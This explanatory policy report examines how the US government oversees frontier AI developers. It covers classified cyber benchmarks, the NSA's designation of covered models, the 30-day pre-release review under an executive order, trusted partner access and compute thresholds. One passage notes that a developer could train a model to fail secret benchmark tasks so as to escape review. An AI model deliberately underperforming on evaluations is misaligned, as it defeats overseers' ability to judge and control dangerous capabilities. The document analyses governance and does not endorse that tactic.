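# Government equity stakes, pre-release review and trusted partner lists as means of controlling frontier AI developers

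## Frontier developers, model releases and the ways a government can influence them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States, the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Until recently, these companies decided largely on their own when to release a model and to whom. Governments have begun to use four instruments to influence that choice. They can take an equity stake, meaning ownership of shares in the company, or conduct a pre-release review, in which officials examine a model before it is released. They can also help choose trusted partners, the organisations that get a model before the general public, and run classified benchmarks, secret tests that determine which models fall under review. Much of the American record for 2026 consists of press accounts of private talks and unpublished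 government procedures, so it matters whether a claim comes from a signed document or an unnamed official.

### From training to release

A frontier developer produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Training adjusts these weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it, or remove the behaviour that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A customer who can use the model only through the developer's service is limited to what the developer permits.

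Internal use of a model begins during training and continues afterward. Staff test the model and also put it to work, sometimes for weeks before outsiders know it exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes such a period for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off most of the events of 2026. Published on the day the model was announced, it reports that a small team at the company had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws in widely used software. Later incidents with unreleased models confirmed that a model can affect the world outside the company at this stage.

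Next, the developer may give limited access to chosen outsiders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for defensive security work, gave access to Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These organisations used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they never held the weights.

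A public service works in the same way, except that anyone can sign up, and the developer usually adds filters that block the most dangerous requests. The developer can still switch the service off. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers after a letter from the Commerce Department (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

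When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model of this kind on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the US government's model-testing body. CAISSI's testers could assess GLM-5.2 but had no way to withdraw it.

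Developers do not always follow these steps in order, and many never publish weights at all. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class at scale once it had better safeguards. Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access, with fewer blocks for those who qualify. Because release is less and less a single date, a rule that applies "before release" has to specify which users and which version of the model it means.

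### Control, and six things a government may gain

Control here means the power to make a developer do something it would not otherwise have done. This definition is difficult to apply because it requires guessing what the company would have done if left alone.

Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government influenced a release decision. On 10 April 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back from the public "until our officials have figured everything out", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days earlier Anthropic had announced the restriction as its own decision. Officials had a good deal of control if the company's earlier discussions with the government produced the decision, and none if it would have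 restricted the model anyway, but the two accounts don't establish which happened.

*Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials asked Anthropic to pause wider access to Mythos for operators of critical digital infrastructure. This may be a better example of government control, because it at least suggests that Anthropic had a plan the government could interrupt. However, it was still a request, and it reached the public second-hand.

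People often conflate several kinds of government influence, though a government can have one without the others. The least intrusive is access to information. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet public, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safety guardrails so that testers could see what the models were capable of, including things the guardrails would normally block. This information doesn't change a developer's plans, but officials who lack it have little basis for asking for anything else.

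Early access also gives the government, or the people who defend computer systems, time to prepare before everyone else has the model. The value of this time depends on how fast they can work. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026 (EO 14409), allows for the government to have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. A month is long enough to learn how bad the problem is, but probably too short to fix it.

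When a government sets conditions on release, it accepts that the model will go out but shapes how. It might limit who can use the model, require filters on certain requests, or insist on better protection for the weights, and the developer can go ahead by complying. A veto removes that option, because its holder can simply forbid the release. Legally, a veto is a consent right, a right to forbid a specified act until the holder agrees. This differs from a request that a company finds it imprudent to refuse. In May 2026, some US officials favoured a system that would give the government information and time through first access to new models, but no veto over their commercial release, according to the New York Times account in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

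Direction means telling the company what to build or whom to serve, which goes further than any decision about release. The Pentagon tried this in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its guardrails on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that could in theory compel the company to hand over its technology for military use. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. The government could hurt the company, but on this evidence it did not get what it asked for. The ability to punish gives a government control only if the company would rather comply than be punished.

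Finally, a government can earn income from dividends or from selling shares at a profit. Reported talks about government shares in AI companies have made this a current topic. Income alone gives a government no power over a developer, since a holder of non-voting shares collects money but has no say in the company's decisions. A government that profits from a developer's sales also has a reason to let those sales proceed.

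In what follows these six gains (information, time, conditions, veto, direction and income) serve as the measure of each instrument.

### The American agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Under EO 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those above a secret threshold of cyber capability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. The Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for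 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of their models.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, around the time that Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre is small for its task. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier,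 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House outright. Critics fear that the tests will become less independent. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre money and attention.

### What an executive order can and cannot require

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, whose agencies must carry it out. It can place a duty on a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power.

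In 1952, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power a few years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held the order invalid despite the wartime emergency. A president who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous AI model could cite a similar emergency, but without a statute would face a similar objection.

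EO 14409 stays within what a president can order without Congress. Its framework for developers is voluntary, it disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, and it tells agencies to act consistently with "applicable law". Executive Order 14434, on "super intelligence", has the same limits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties, and that only Congress can alter the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Trump could change what his officials call the technology and ask them to draft a bill.

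A president can still direct agencies to use the many laws Congress has already passed. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act. The June letter to Anthropic was an export-control directive. The government is also a large customer and can, within limits, take its business elsewhere. The force of any demand on a developer therefore depends on which statute or contract supports it. An executive order by itself is also easy to undo, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's on his first day back in office.

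Voluntary schemes can also become binding. EO 14409 does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warned that this omission leaves agencies free to create incentives for joining, and that voluntary standards may later become requirements for government contracts.

### How Mythos Preview changed US policy

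The Trump administration came into office opposed to this kind of oversight. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 conference in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building", not by worrying about safety. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write working attacks that exploited them.

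Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous generation. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, to turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. These are the company's own results, and it could not publish the details outsiders would need to check them because most of the flaws remained unpatched. It paid outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody had trained the model specifically for this, which is perhaps the most important claim in their assessment for policy. The ability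 came from general improvement in coding and reasoning, which every frontier developer is pursuing.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, anonymous sources told Bloomberg. The Journal reported that Vance was "alarmed" on an April call with the chief executives of the main AI companies. The White House put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in charge of the response. In early May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

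Arrangements for testing models existed before Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and Reuters described the May agreements as fulfilling a pledge that the administration had made in July 2025. But Mythos Preview led an administration that had treated oversight as an obstacle to want more oversight sooner.

White House officials still disagreed about how much more to ask of developers. On 21 May Trump declined to sign a draft order that asked for up to 90 days of access before release, saying that it "could have been a blocker" to American innovation. Twelve days later he signed an order that cut the period to 30 days. CIO Dive reported that the two versions did not otherwise differ significantly. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August, but the government did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing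 AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the unknowns. In late September six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

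### Where the four instruments act

Classified benchmarks apply first, while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. Pre-release review follows, before outside partners get access, and the trusted partner list then determines who those partners are. An equity stake applies to the company as a whole, so any votes that come with the shares could affect every stage, including the decision to train a model. None of these four measures can recall a model once the developer has published its weights.

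## Classified benchmarks and the threshold that makes a model subject to review

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. For example, it might be a hundred programs with known flaws, scored by how many a model can exploit. A threshold is the score at which a consequence follows, and a designation is an official's decision that a particular model has reached that score. A government can have an excellent benchmark and still set the threshold too high, or set it sensibly and then misjudge a model that scores close to it. It can also publish one of the three and keep another secret. Under EO 14409, the benchmark and the threshold are secret, and outsiders do not know which models have received a designation.

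### Who builds the test and who applies it

Section 3(a) of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to develop the benchmark. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the section.

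The director of the NSA then makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials. This second list omits the Treasury and NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it can contribute to the design of the test but has no guaranteed role in interpreting the result.

The order is unclear about who decides whether a model meets the threshold. The words "such a determination" follow a sentence about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the NSA director only sets it, and the order names nobody to apply it. Most readers have taken the words to cover both setting the threshold and applying it. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) described the agency as gaining authority to benchmark models and to designate them. The Federation of American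 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the section the same way and objects to it for that reason.

The order gives no reason for putting both jobs in one office, but a plausible one is that few other agencies have the knowledge a separate verifier would need. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff can tell a working attack from one that only looks convincing. They also have the clearances to write tasks around flaws that few people know about. The NSA seems keen to do the work, too. Its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

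It is less certain whether the government has enough skilled people. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to keep up with new models. He pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. In an AI version, developers would supply money and experts, and the government would supply authority.

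A designation marks a model as one that the developer may submit for government review before trusted partners get it. The designation does not by itself stop a release, and the order provides no way to appeal it. Of the six gains, the benchmark mainly gives the government information.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by recall. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Such models learn the particular questions rather than the skill being tested. If a test triggers government review, a developer that knows the tasks could also avoid review by training its model to fail them while keeping most of its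 other abilities.

Publishing the tasks could also help attackers, because a realistic cyber test may contain an unpatched flaw or a technique that the NSA itself uses. Even publishing the pass mark could suggest to foreign governments which attacks American officials think they can withstand.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks, but not everything else. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark Scale built with CAISSI, shows how much a tester can disclose. Scale kept the 600 questions private so that no model would have seen them, but it described their subjects and how experts reviewed them, and reported that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Anthropic did something similar in April when it published Mythos Preview's exploit counts but withheld most of the flaws.

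The main problem for developers is that they cannot predict whether a model will be subject to review. A company may have signed customers and reserved computing power for a launch before it learns that officials want the model for a month. The obvious response is to show the NSA every strong model early. An undisclosed threshold can therefore bring in more models than a published one would, which suits an agency that wants to see all of them.

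Smaller companies have less contact with officials, so they are less likely to learn informally where the threshold is. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared a market that favoured closed, "government-approved" models.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers regularly discover broken questions and faulty scoring in published benchmarks because they can read the tasks. Similar errors in a classified benchmark will remain until someone with a clearance notices them.

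### The unpublished framework

EO 14409 calls only the benchmarking process classified. The voluntary framework, which sets out how developers ask for a determination and give access, is a separate document. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework, emphasizes this distinction.

On 3 August 2026 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (press coverage quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). The next day officials went through the document with a group of large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else.

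The public knows about the framework's contents only through people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered frontier model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. According to Fortune's source, neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. If these accounts are right, the framework is broader than section 3(a), because national security risks include more than hacking, but also narrower, because it leaves out open-weight models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later, however, that officials were considering adding open-weight models.

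A "state-of-the-art" standard would also make the threshold move over time. A model subject to review this year might not be next year, once better models exist, even if it can still break into the same hospital's computer systems. A fixed score on a fixed set of tasks does not have this problem, but the public record does not show which standard officials use.

A column in Semafor defended the secrecy. It conceded that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but argued that the government has no real standard to hide yet. It compared AI to aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of experience and regulation. The column argued that the guidelines exist to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which any state would want to keep private.

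The head-start argument is a good reason to classify test results, but a much weaker reason to keep a procedure secret. The comparison with aircraft also weakens the column's conclusion. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Secretary to investigate flying accidents and make their causes public, when people still had a lot to learn about flight. Similarly, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the federal road-safety agency shares its crash-test data with the public, while CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. And if officials have no settled standard, they would probably benefit from outside help, since according to the column, most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector.

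### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. It argues in its complaint that secrecy prevents Congress from overseeing the rules, courts from identifying and reviewing decisions, and companies from learning why they are outside the scheme. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

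In its complaint, the group asks for the framework's text, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal basis. It explicitly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds, so developers would still not know them even if the group won everything it asked for.

So far it has obtained very little. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the letter and its accompanying index.

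The index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government identified only one record on the scheme's legal basis, and it is withholding that record as well. The record is a draft executive order from May that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

One ground for withholding the framework is the Act's national security exemption, the first on its list, which covers only information that officials have properly classified. But in August an official treated the framework as unclassified. Somebody may have classified it afterwards, or some passages may have been classified all along, though it is then odd that the agencies could not release the remaining pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

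### Thresholds that a developer can calculate

Other laws base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train the model, which a developer can check for itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26, ten times as many, as did the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order. Mintz (2026) notes that New York and Illinois also define covered models by computing power.

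A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The model would fall just above the European compute threshold and far below the Californian one, and the developer would know this before training began. A capability test, by contrast, can only be run on a model that already exists, so the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time the NSA can designate it.

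Compute thresholds are weak because they measure effort rather than the abilities governments worry about. Better data and training methods let a later model do more with the same number of operations. A compute figure would not reveal a jump like Mythos Preview's on the Firefox test unless the company had also used far more compute. A company can also improve results after training by giving the model better tools or more time to work on each problem. A compute threshold also triggers review of large models that have no unusual skill at hacking.

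Export rules on AI chips show how companies can design around a published threshold. The rule that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 covered any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This measure is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Engineers can calculate this score while designing a chip. Chipmakers had responded to an earlier version of the controls with products just under its limits, which is partly why Commerce rewrote the rule.

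The Commerce Department briefly applied the same approach to models. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration moved to rescind it that May.

Companies have a reason to design models that stay under a published threshold, and they have to guess where a secret one lies. The two kinds of threshold can be combined. In Europe, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The United States might publish a compute figure above which developers should request the classified test. Developers would then know when to request it, although they still couldn't predict the result.

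### What ten attempts can establish

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has a cyber test that could serve as the basis for a threshold. A model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The scores are public, but they don't reveal how to attack a real company.

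Ten attempts is a small sample. If each attempt is independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (95% interval). The improvement from three to six may also be partly luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would give the newer version six or more of the nine about 18% of the time.

This matters once a score has consequences. Take a rule that designates a model if it succeeds at least twice in ten attempts. The rule is invented for illustration, since the real one is secret. A model with a true success rate of 30% escapes designation if it succeeds once or not at all:

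0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.028 + 0.121 ≈ 0.15

So the test misses it about 15% of the time. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 10%, gets two or more successes with this probability:

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 ≈ 0.26

The government would designate the weaker model about 26% of the time. Moving the cutoff reduces one of these errors but increases the other. More attempts can reduce both.

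| Illustrative rule | Chance of missing a model with a 30% success rate | Chance of designating a model with a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 3% | 65% |
| At least 2 in 10 | 15% | 26% |
| At least 3 in 10 | 38% | 7% |
| At least 8 in 40 | 6% | 4% |

Repeated testing raises a developer's chance of triggering the two-in-ten rule. If the NSA tests three versions of a model during development, each with a true rate of 10%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one triggers it.

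Designating the 10% model may be reasonable, because an attacker who can try twenty times with it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the failures don't alert anyone. A sensible threshold depends on how easily an attacker can retry and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. Officials have to make that judgment whether or not they publish it, and at present nobody outside the government can check how they made it or how many attempts they used.

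### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes to open the process to a few outsiders without publishing the tests. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision, as it does in FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

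According to the proposal, an additional assessor would require time and money, but this is manageable because the contracts exist. That seems right for checking the benchmark, which an assessor could do before any particular model arrives. It's less clear for individual designations, where a second opinion might take up days that a developer would rather spend preparing a launch.

These assessors would be well placed to find a broken scoring script or a rule that relies on too few attempts. They would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. A developer would still have to guess where the threshold was unless officials also published more.

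The external auditors in the separate White House accord would instead monitor model safety, according to CNA. The companies choose and pay these auditors, and the published commitments don't give the auditors access to the NSA's benchmark.

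## Pre-release review: notification, delay and approval

Once the NSA has designated a model, EO 14409 invites the developer to let officials examine it before anyone else outside the company gets it. Some pre-release reviews do not let the government stop a release. The quickest way to compare review schemes is by what happens if the government objects to a release or never answers.

Under notification, a developer tells the government about a model and can then release it at any time. Under a timed delay, the developer must wait for a fixed period and can then release the model unless officials have used another legal power to stop it. Under approval, the developer cannot release the model until the government agrees.

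| Kind of review | If the government stays silent | If the government objects | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | Information |
| Timed delay | The release goes ahead when the period ends | The same, unless another law lets officials stop it | Information and time |
| Approval | The release waits | The developer changes the plan or gives it up | Information, time, conditions and a veto |

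Agencies miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, such as holidays and staff shortages. Under a timed delay, the developer can then release the model before the agency has finished examining it. If release requires approval, the developer has to keep waiting even if the model is harmless, so an understaffed agency can block a release as effectively as one that opposes it.

### The CAISI agreements

The US government started with a looser arrangement than any of these, the CAISI testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026. By the time CAISI signed the 2026 agreements, it had renegotiated the 2024 ones to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

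The agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims and mentions no waiting period or right to object. If testers find that a safeguard is easy to defeat, the developer can fix it or release the model anyway.

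The centre's record of more than 40 evaluations shows that developers were willing to hand over their models. But NIST did not disclose how many evaluations led a company to change or postpone anything, so it is unclear how much influence the testers had.

### From 90 days to 30

An early unsigned draft of the executive order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May it had become the voluntary, 90-day version that Trump declined to sign. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancelled signing to overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the administration's former AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

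The signed order cut the 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The only other notable change the firm found was that NIST's part in the consultations would go through the Commerce Secretary. BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the president signed practically the same document.

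Cooksey is right about the government's powers, which the cut did not change. But the cut reduced the government's maximum head start by two-thirds, which mainly affects the people who have to repair software before the model spreads.

### When the 30 days fall

Under section 3(b)(ii) of the White House text of the order, developers give officials access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists describes this timing correctly, but many accounts say the 30 days come before public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, wrote of up to 30 days to assess models "before they are released", and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) used similar words.

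Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, the government could have the model from 2 August, 60 days before the public. On the mistaken reading, officials would first see it on 1 September, the same day as the partners.

The order sets no length for the partner stage, so it could last a day or a year. It also doesn't cover a developer that skips the partners and releases straight to the public, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still meet the order's terms.

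### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops agencies from using section 3 as their legal basis for a licence, but section 5(a) preserves whatever authority they have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore invoke export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order without contradicting it. Lennett reads section 3(c) as forbidding such requirements, which goes further than the text.

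Under section 5(c), the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials ask for 45 days instead of 30, a developer can't sue them for breaking the order. The developer might be able to challenge a formal decision under general administrative law, but a request for more time made by phone is much harder to challenge in court.

On paper, EO 14409 offers a timed delay that a developer may decline. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised clients that they might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners if they declined. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary published by Mondaq, concluded that the order does not create an approval regime but seems intended to produce a similar result through voluntary participation.

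Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". They could both be right, because the order imposes no duties on a company that refuses but leaves officials plenty of room to pressure one that wants to stay on good terms with them.

### How a review would run

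*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. Officials finished the framework days later and kept it private. The public text leaves several choices open at each step, and those choices determine how much power the government gets.

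A review begins when a developer asks, under section 3(b)(i), whether a model still under development counts as covered. Officials need access to the model to answer, but the 30-day limit applies only to models that are already covered. If the NSA took three weeks to decide and then used its full 30 days, the developer would have given access for 51 days.

The review period could start when the developer files its request, when testers have a working copy, or when the NSA makes its designation. Developers will prefer the earliest start and testers the latest. The order instead counts back from the developer's planned release date, which works only if that date doesn't change.

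Developers also keep changing their models. If a company retrains its model on day 20, the testers have spent almost three weeks on a version that nobody will use. Restarting the review period after every change would delay companies for fixing problems that the testers found. If it never restarted, a company could submit a weak version and release a strong one. The sensible compromise is to restart it only for changes that could make the model more dangerous, although somebody has to decide which changes those are.

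Testers may use the model on the developer's servers or run a copy in a government facility. On the developer's servers, company staff could see the NSA's questions, which may be secret. A government copy avoids this but gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Testers also have to choose between a version with its safeguards removed, which shows what the model can do, and the version customers will get, which shows how much of that ability customers can use. A good review would need both. The order asks for protections on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but doesn't settle where testers will run the model or which version they will test.

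The order provides for only one finding, which is whether a model is covered. An official who has concerns can express them in any form, and the company has to guess how serious they are. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a closed list of outcomes instead. The government could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit it to certain users, delay it for a fixed time while gathering evidence, or restrict it under a named law. It would give written reasons for each decision.

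The order doesn't specify what happens when the 30 days run out, so the developer can legally release the model. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, wants an explicit rule that the developer can go ahead unless officials invoke a specific legal power to hold the model longer. If testers found something alarming on day 29, officials might have no statute that fits. A limited emergency power passed by Congress would be a better remedy for that than a review without a deadline, which would also hold up every model in which testers find nothing.

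### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy's article offers a test for whether a review is a real procedure or a way for officials to do as they please. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
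5. What will the public learn, and when?

The published order specifies the review process poorly. It identifies cyber capability as the subject of review but keeps the threshold secret. It sets a maximum of 30 days but doesn't define when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it expires. It has no criteria for trusted partners, no appeal and no public reporting. De Mooy wants at least yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, none of which would reveal how to attack a computer.

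Companies that officials briefed in August may know more of the answers. A bank that has built its fraud detection on a frontier model was probably not briefed, though it too will suffer if the model becomes unavailable.

De Mooy favours public screening criteria, based on computing power or known abilities, so that developers know when to expect the secret test. She also describes written reasons and an appeal to another authority as minimum rights in "every other domain", but the United States has not always granted them.

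### Encryption, drugs and foreign investment

American export rules for encryption use notification, delay and approval. For many ordinary products, a company classifies the product itself and sends a yearly report to the Commerce Department and the NSA. For more sensitive products, it files technical details, and after 30 days it may export to most private customers unless Commerce has objected. Sales of some of these products to foreign governments require a licence. Commerce may put a request on hold while it seeks more information, and the time on hold doesn't count towards the 30 days.

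EO 14409 sets a similar number of days but treats every covered model the same, whether the developer plans to offer it to twenty banks or publish its weights. Encryption reviewers also work largely from documents, while model testers have to run experiments whose length is hard to predict.

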